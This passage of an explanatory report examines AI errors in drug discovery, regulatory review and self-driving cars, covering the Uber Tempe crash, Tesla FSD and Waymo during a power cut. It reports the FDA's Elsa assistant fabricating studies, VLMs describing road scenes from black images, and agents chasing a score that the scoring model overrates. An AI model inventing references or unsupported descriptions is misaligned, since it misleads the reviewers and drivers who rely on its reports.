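| Boltz-2 | 53% |
| DOCK3.7 (docking) | 40% |

Docking came last even though it used an experimental structure of the protein, which the co-folding models did not have. AlphaFold 3's confidence score also helped distinguish correct positions from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.76, similar to the better uncertainty measures for chatbots. Accuracy hardly depended on how closely a ligand's chemical structure resembled those in the training data.

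This result seems to contradict the 2,600-system test because the two teams measured similarity differently. Kim, Correy and colleagues compared chemical structures. Škrinjar and colleagues compared how ligands sit in their pockets, and warn that chemically different molecules can sit in almost the same way. Up to 326 other structures of ligands with Mac1 were already public before the models' training ended, so the pocket was familiar, as it often is in an established drug project. The result supports using these models to develop a known series of molecules further, but provides little evidence of how well they would work on a new target.

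The models also missed the less common shapes of the protein. In 20 of the experimental structures, a loop had moved about 8 ångströms to open the pocket, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these structures. *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* (2026) found a similar error in predictions of LRRK2, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. The models placed an inhibitor within 1.3 ångströms of its true position, but most of them gave a nearby residue the standard orientation instead of the unusual one an experiment had revealed in 2025. A chemist who used such a structure to add an atom to the drug could be fitting the atom into a gap that doesn't exist in the real protein.

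#### Predicting how strongly a molecule binds

Boltz-2 also predicts binding strength, which developers need to decide what to test. For Mac1, its predictions tracked measured potency better than the other scores. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), Boltz-2 separated real hits from false ones in very large screens with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 for docking. Yet its score was insensitive to the ligand's position and to mutations in the binding site, both of which should affect binding.

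The likely reason is that Boltz-2 recognises kinds of molecule that tend to bind. *Early-Enrichment Hit Discovery via Reversible-Work c(t) Estimation in Metadynamics (CTMD)* (2026) found that it did very well on JAK2, a heavily studied drug target, but worse than basic docking on AmpC, a bacterial enzyme. It did better where the true binders resembled compounds in its training data. Its scores can save a company a lot of work on familiar targets, but they are least reliable for new kinds of drug, where predictions would be most useful.

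### When a false proposal is useful

Some biologists use "hallucination" for a way of designing new proteins. Anishchenko and colleagues introduced it in 2021 in *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*. They started from random amino-acid sequences, for which a structure-prediction network predicted only blurred structures. They then changed one residue at a time and kept the changes that sharpened the predicted structure, until the network predicted a definite fold for a sequence unlike any in nature.

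They then produced 129 of the proteins in bacteria. Of these, 27 formed stable single units with spectra that matched the predicted type of structure. The team determined the full structures of three, which all closely matched the designs. About one design in five passed the first tests, an impressive result for new proteins, but the network had predicted a clear structure for all of them.

A designed sequence is a proposal, and it becomes a false claim only if someone reports, without checking, that it folds. The network made the list of guesses short enough to test, and the experiment confirmed a few of them.

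#### How good the filter has to be

Laboratory tests can also be wrong, and their errors matter more when good proposals are rare. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 molecules and ten of them bind. A test that detects 90% of binders and wrongly passes 5% of the rest would pass nine real binders and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of the apparent hits would be real. A second test with the same error rates would leave about eight real binders and two or three false ones. This assumes the two tests fail independently, but a molecule that interferes with both could pass each time.

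Filters cannot recover what the model left out. If the model ranked an eleventh binder too low to be tested in the laboratory, the results would not show that it had been missed.

The filter disappears when one model judges another's proposals. In *SEISMO* (2026), language-model agents proposed molecules and used Boltz-2's predicted chance of binding as feedback. The researchers chose a target with no known binders so that the agents could not recall the answer. That was sensible for testing how well the agents search, but it left no known binders to check the score against. An agent that searches for high scores will find both molecules that bind well and molecules that Boltz-2 overrates, and the score cannot be used to distinguish them.

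Protein designers face the same problem. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) warns against relying on folding models as judges, partly because reversing the charges around ATP barely changed the predicted position or the confidence. In *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026), a better redesign tool raised Boltz-2's average confidence score for the protein-ligand contact from 0.826 to 0.901. The gain is a reason to make and test those proteins, but it doesn't show that they bind more strongly.

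#### False descriptions and better predictions

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Can Hallucinations Help?* that false text can improve predictions. They asked language models to describe molecules from their written chemical formulas, and the descriptions were often wrong. Adding a description to a prompt about the molecule's properties significantly improved accuracy for some of the seven models they tested on five datasets. Descriptions by GPT-4o gave the most consistent gains.

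This shows that an unreliable description can be useful, but not that its errors cause the improvement. A description can be wrong about one chemical group and right about three others, and the extra text may steer the model towards relevant knowledge. Yuan and colleagues suggest that false statements about structure may increase the model's confidence, which would be a worrying way to gain accuracy. They also identified more than 18,000 "beneficial" hallucinations. Any change to a prompt will turn some wrong answers into right ones by chance, so this count means little without the number of right answers that became wrong. A cleaner test would give the same model true and false descriptions of the same molecule, matched for length and detail.

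The datasets already contained the correct answers, so the researchers could tell when the false text had helped. A developer working on a new molecule would have no known answers to check against.

### Language models in chemistry and drug safety

Language models can answer many chemistry questions correctly, which makes their gaps easy to overlook. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions. On average, the best models outscored the best human chemists in the study, but they did poorly on some basic tasks and gave overconfident answers. Those models are now out of date, but this combination of high scores, basic errors and overconfidence is risky for a reader who judges a model by its best answers.

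Errors in safety reports are harder to catch by experiment. When a doctor reports that a patient became ill after taking a drug, staff record the drug, the reaction and the timing, and regulators look for patterns across many reports. A language model that summarises or translates the report can add a reaction that never happened or omit one that did. An invented reaction may cause a false alarm that somebody investigates, but an omitted one makes the drug look slightly safer, and the summary gives no sign that anything is missing.

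Software can catch some of these errors by comparing the model's text with the original report. *The need for guardrails with large language models in pharmacovigilance* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that flags any drug name or reaction that appears in only one of the two. This would catch an invented drug, but not a correct drug name attached to the wrong date or dose.

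### Elsa at the FDA

In June 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may go on sale, launched Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model. The agency said it was using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical protocols. Two days after the launch, Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, reported that some employees found it accurate and helpful while others had received wrong answers. Later that month, agency officials told a conference that they had taken critical steps to ensure Elsa would not hallucinate like other AI tools, according to Regulatory Focus.

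On 23 July, CNN reported that Elsa was making up studies, according to three employees. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* notes that they also complained of it misrepresenting real research. One said that any output they lacked time to double-check was unreliable. CNN's story as carried by NBC Palm Springs (2025) adds that Elsa could not open many of the documents reviewers need to judge a product's safety and effectiveness. If so, the missing-input problem may also have affected its answers.

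The agency partly conceded the criticism. Its head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, said Elsa was no different from many other large language models, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. Commissioner Martin Makary acknowledged that it could "potentially hallucinate" and said staff did not have to use it. Gizmodo quotes an FDA spokesman who complained that CNN had mischaracterised the information the agency provided.

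The employees were anonymous, but their accounts are good evidence that Elsa produced false references, since the agency conceded that this was possible. The accounts don't show how often it happened. They describe time lost to checking but don't report any drug that the FDA wrongly approved or rejected. The June assurance was itself a mistake, because a reviewer who believed it would have had less reason to check.

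### Harm, wasted work and possible risk

The clearest harm from false outputs in drug development so far is wasted work. Scientists make proteins that don't fold and test molecules that don't bind. They did this before AI too, so it is useful to compare the number of failures per success with and without a model. A model that makes many false proposals can still save money if it lowers that number.

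Larger losses are plausible but harder to document. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (2026) argues that modelling errors can misdirect a project and waste substantial time and money. A company that spent a year working from a wrong structure would rarely publish that fact, and it would struggle to separate the effect of that error from the other reasons drug projects fail.

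A false structure is unlikely to harm a patient directly. The resulting molecule must still work in cells and animals and then in trials, and a drug that passes those tests works even if the structure behind it was wrong. Errors in text about safety face fewer later checks. If a summary omits a liver injury, no later experiment is certain to reveal it, and patients may go on taking the drug.

### What regulators ask for

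The European Medicines Agency (EMA) follows similar reasoning in a 2024 reflection paper on AI. It considers drug discovery mostly low-risk because a poor model mainly hurts the company that uses it. Stricter principles apply if the results become part of the evidence for approval.

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks companies to show that a model is credible for a particular use. A company first defines the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role. It then assesses the risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Next, it plans and runs tests, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough. If it is not, the company can add other evidence, improve the model or give it a smaller role.

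In one of the FDA's examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. It wants to use a model to predict which trial participants can go home after a dose and which need 24 hours of monitoring in hospital. If the model's output alone determines who goes home, a single error could kill someone, so the company needs strong evidence that the model is reliable. It would need less evidence if everyone stayed in hospital and the output only helped staff plan their rounds.

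In January 2026, the EMA and FDA published ten shared principles for AI in drug development, which include clearly stating what a model will be used for and testing it in proportion to the risk. The principles are broad and set no acceptable rate of hallucination. A single rate would make little sense because an invented protein shape and an invented safety result have very different consequences.

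The FDA's draft does not cover drug discovery. It covers the use of AI to write a regulatory submission only if this affects patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A false reference in the background section of a file could therefore fall outside the draft's credibility test. The EMA's paper addresses this case more directly and warns that language models tend to produce plausible but erroneous or incomplete text. The EMA expects companies to check that all such text is correct before they submit it.

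## Driving: acting on a scene the system has misread

A driverless car acts on its software's output before anyone can check it. At 45 mph (72 km/h), the car travels about 20 metres every second, and the software has to turn sensor data into steering and braking in less than a second. The software usually works in stages, and an error in one stage can pass to the next without any sign that the first stage's output was uncertain.

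NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes these stages in a car that Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018:

- **Sensing.** Eight radars, 11 cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, scanned the surroundings.
- **Perception.** Software combined the sensor data, tracked each object and labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
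- **Prediction.** The software estimated where each object would go, using its earlier positions and a typical goal for its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would usually get the goal of continuing along that lane.
- **Planning.** The software chose a path and speed that avoided the predicted paths.
- **Control.** The car steered, accelerated or braked to follow the plan.

A wrong label can therefore lead to a wrong prediction, and then to a plan that sends the car into someone's path. Some newer designs use a single network to turn camera images into driving commands. This removes the labels, but the network can still misread the scene.

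### Whether a misreading is a hallucination

Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, argues that driving software and chatbots fail for the same reason. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she writes that both use statistical patterns to guess the next word or steering input, and that both perform poorly when information is missing. The trucking magazine Land Line, reporting on her study of crashes, uses the term "computer vision hallucinations" for cars "seeing things that are not there".

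Cummings's main example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the regulator closed its investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. That weakens the claim that phantom braking is dangerous, but not the claim that it happens. Cummings also wrote that its cause was still unknown, so calling it a hallucination assumes an explanation that nobody had confirmed.

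There is a good case for reserving "hallucination" for generated text and images. Engineers already have more exact terms for perception errors, such as false positive, missed detection and misclassification. "Hallucination" fits only false positives, yet missing a real pedestrian is usually worse than braking for an imaginary one. A detector also works from measurements of a real scene, whereas a chatbot asked for Kalai's birthday may have no relevant information.

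However, one of Cummings's examples fits the term well. In March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said its model had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and had rejected lidar data that showed the true position. The model's estimate was plausible but contradicted its input, much as a chatbot's answer can contradict a document in its prompt.

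### Confidence about unfamiliar objects

Perception software often uses a classifier, a network that picks a label from a fixed list. It computes a score *z* for each label and usually converts the scores into probabilities with the same kind of formula that a language model uses for tokens:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The formula always makes the probabilities add up to 1, even when every available label is wrong. Suppose the only labels are vehicle, pedestrian and bicycle, and a mattress falls off a lorry. If the scores are 1, 3 and 1, the classifier labels the mattress a pedestrian with 79% confidence.

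The mattress is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those in the training data. Ideally, the classifier would spread its probability evenly over the labels, which would at least signal doubt. But in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a common type of network almost always puts nearly all its probability on one label when an input is far enough from its training data.

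These networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive numbers unchanged. The units divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input. If an input keeps moving in one direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing unless the leading scores change at exactly the same rate. With two labels and a gap that starts at zero and grows by 2 points per step, confidence is 88% after one step, 98% after two and 99.8% after three.

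The theorem applies to cameras only in a limited way, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, so no image can be infinitely far from the training images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence can't become arbitrarily high on such bounded inputs. The proof therefore doesn't predict how a particular car will label a mattress, but it still shows that a classifier's high confidence is no evidence that the object resembles anything it has learned.

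Hein and colleagues also proposed a remedy for images. During training, they search near each input that is far from the training data for the point where the network is most confident, and penalise high confidence there. They report that this greatly lowered confidence on such inputs without making the classifier worse at its original task.

A simpler precaution is to add a label for unknown objects. Uber's test car had one, "other", but such a label helps only if the later stages of the system respond to it cautiously.

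### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car approached at about 45 mph under the software's control, with an operator in the driver's seat. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, and the system tracked her until the impact, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. NTSB investigators reconstructed what it did instead:

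| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
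| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Those positions would have shown that the woman was moving steadily across the road. Without them, the software predicted that she would stay still or, after briefly tracking her as a "vehicle" or "bicycle", that she would travel along the left lane like ordinary traffic.

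The label "other" made things worse. The system gave unknown objects no goal, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The label in effect meant that the perception system hadn't identified the object, but the prediction system used it as a definite sign that the object wouldn't move, which was false.

The changing labels could have served as a warning. Like a chatbot that gives a different date each time it is asked, a classifier that keeps switching between "vehicle" and "other" probably can't identify the object. Uber's software acted on each new label and ignored the earlier ones. After the crash, Uber changed it to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes.

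#### Where the seconds went

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software took 4.4 seconds to predict that she would be in the car's way. It then delayed braking for another second, which left 0.2 seconds before impact.

Uber built in that one-second delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the wait began. When the wait ended, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. In that situation it was designed to sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact. The car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit her.

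An earlier correct prediction would probably have let the car stop in time. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it limited sudden changes and took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, so stopping from 44.6 mph would have taken about 42 metres. The recorded speeds suggest that the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the label first changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before the crash. By the time the software predicted a collision, only about 22 metres remained.

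The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, and they found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Contributing factors included Uber's poor safety culture, weak state oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. But Uber had made the operator its main protection against software errors without doing enough to counter the well-known tendency of people to stop paying attention when they supervise a system that usually works.

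### Systems that describe the road in words

The labels in Uber's car were meant for other software. Researchers are now building driving systems around vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Such a model might produce the sentence "The car is slowing down because a cyclist is ahead." Researchers hope that passengers and engineers can check an explanation like this more easily than a list of numbers, but this works only if the explanation is based on what the cameras recorded.

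Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested this by damaging or removing the images. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about what nearby objects are doing, what they will do next, what the car should do and how the car is about to move. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and two models built for driving, on clean images, completely black images and images with 15 kinds of damage, such as fog, a dirty lens and a failed camera.

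The table shows accuracy on the multiple-choice questions for some of the models. Random guessing would get about 33% of the questions about nearby objects right and 25% of those about the car's own movement.

| Model | Nearby objects, clean | Nearby objects, black | Own movement, clean | Own movement, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
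| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

GPT-4o answered questions about nearby objects as accurately with a black image as with a clear one. People got 93.3% of these questions right with clear images, so the images did contain the information needed to answer them. GPT-4o's results on the car's own movement are less revealing, because its accuracy was close to chance even with a clear image and could not fall much further.

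Open-ended answers, which another language model graded, showed the same pattern. GPT-4o's advice on what the car should do scored 75.8 out of 100 with clear images and 73.2 with black ones. Several other models scored much lower without images, but a low score here is not necessarily bad, because the grading rewards correct answers and a model that rightly said it couldn't see anything would probably lose points too.

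A model can describe a road it can't see because the questions contain clues, such as which camera an object appears in and where it is in the frame. The model fills in the rest from general knowledge of traffic. A text-only model answered questions about missing chest X-rays in a similar way. Biased data can also make such guesses look like skill. In the dataset that Xie and colleagues started from, the correct answer about the car's own movement was "going straight" 78.6% of the time, so they had to rebalance the data.

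#### Recognising a bad image without acting on it

The models could sometimes recognise damaged images. When the question mentioned the damage, such as by referring to a snowy day, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, by 4 to 14 points. The models' replies also contained more expressions of uncertainty, and some included a statement that the image was too poor to answer from. Part of the fall in accuracy may therefore reflect appropriate caution.

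Without such a hint, models often answered as if they could see the scene clearly. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, correctly identified the type of weather or motion damage in 62% to 80% of cases when asked directly. Yet when asked about traffic, it answered "going ahead" whatever the damage. Xie and colleagues call this kind of generic answer a form of hallucination. The term fits it better than it fits phantom braking, because the model describes a scene plausibly without using the evidence that would support the description.

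The models in this test date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test used questions about still images, so no model was steering a car.

A driving model may also give a reason for an action that is not the real cause. It might write "slowing for the cyclist" and brake, but both outputs could come from a general tendency to slow down at junctions. Researchers could check by removing the cyclist from the images and running the model again. If the model still braked, the cyclist was probably not the reason, or at least not the only one. If it still mentioned a cyclist, it had invented one. Without such a test, the explanation is weak evidence of why the car acted, just as a chatbot's stated confidence is weak evidence of whether its answer is right.

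### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Millions of cars already depend on software to detect when their cameras have a poor view. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It uses cameras alone to detect what is ahead. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added a "degradation detection system" that is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

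NHTSA has been investigating that system since October 2024. In March 2026, it announced that the investigation had moved to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage covering about 3.2 million vehicles (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and planned to examine six more incidents.

In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In such cases, the software behaves as if the road were clear, and the absence of a warning falsely suggests to the driver that it can detect what is ahead.

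Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In 2025, Tesla told investors that a new way of processing camera data eliminated the problem of glare. In March 2026, however, NHTSA still had no information on when the update to the detection system had gone out or which cars had it.

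NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they needed to step in. It also quotes public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. Tesla had until 12 August to reply.

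Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way in October. NHTSA has not ruled that the system is defective. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes among millions of cars would require knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility with FSD on. The true number of crashes may be higher, because NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

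#### False alarms against missed hazards

A company could make its cars warn or brake at the slightest doubt, but they would often do so needlessly. As with the penalty for wrong answers on a test, the best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing an obstacle is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability of a real obstacle is above 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 out of 100 stops would be unnecessary. A developer who wants a smoother ride will be tempted to raise the threshold, as Uber in effect did with its one-second delay.

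On the day the regulator wrote to Tesla about missed hazards, it announced the end of its investigation into unexpected braking. In the letter, the regulator also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards.

### Why a moving car cannot simply abstain

A chatbot can reply "I don't know" and leave the user no worse off, but a car traveling at 45 mph keeps moving when its driving system stops producing commands. The car has to slow down, stop, hand control to a driver or request human help, and each option has its own risks.

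Slowing down is the nearest thing to a hedged answer. A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see, *d*. If it takes *t* seconds to start braking, its speed *v* has to satisfy

*vt* + *v*² / 2*a* ≤ *d*

where *a* is the braking rate. With a rate of 7 metres per second squared and 1.5 seconds for a human driver to take over, the highest safe speed is about 40 mph when visibility is 50 metres and 28 mph when it is 30 metres. The calculation works only if the software knows how far it can see, which is exactly what was in doubt in the Tesla crashes.

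Stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous. In June 2022, a Cruise car began a left turn across traffic, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn, and stopped in the middle of the junction. The other car went straight and hit it, injuring people in both cars. Even a safe stop can block the road. IEEE Spectrum describes a traffic jam that formed when 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the company's remote-operations centre.

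#### What asking for help cost in San Francisco

A revealing test of asking for help came on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that social media videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

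Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that Saturday. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

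The cars had apparently detected an unusual situation and requested help, as their designers intended, but they all encountered it at the same time. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. They can easily handle 300 requests an hour on an ordinary day. If a power cut raises that to 900, the queue grows by 300 an hour, and after two hours a new request has to wait an hour for an answer.

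Some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, according to an analysis from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately.

Waymo's main remedy is to alert its cars to regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should shorten the queue, and the extra information may justify greater confidence. But it also means fewer human checks, so safety depends on how well the cars handle these junctions alone. Waymo describes the 7,000 crossings as successful but does not say how many needed help or how long the delays were.

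### Misreadings in proportion

None of these cases shows whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also misread roads. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier contrasts a surgeon's argument that cities should adopt driverless cars quickly, because more than 39,000 Americans die in crashes in a year, with a book that describes the trials as disturbing.

Waymo reported a little over 100 million miles without a driver in December 2025, which is too few to tell from deaths alone whether its cars are safer than human drivers. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, so 39,000 deaths a year is about 1.2 for every 100 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 30% chance of covering that distance without a death. Injuries and minor collisions are more common, so they give a clearer comparison, provided the human drivers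 used similar streets.

The type of crash matters too. In her IEEE Spectrum article, Cummings put the rate of rear-end collisions for self-driving cars at roughly twice that for human drivers, which is consistent with the cars braking unexpectedly. Most of these collisions do little damage at city speeds, but she warns that a lorry braking for a phantom obstacle could jackknife. Crash rates also leave out the problems caused by cars that stop when the system is uncertain, such as a blocked junction or a delayed ambulance.
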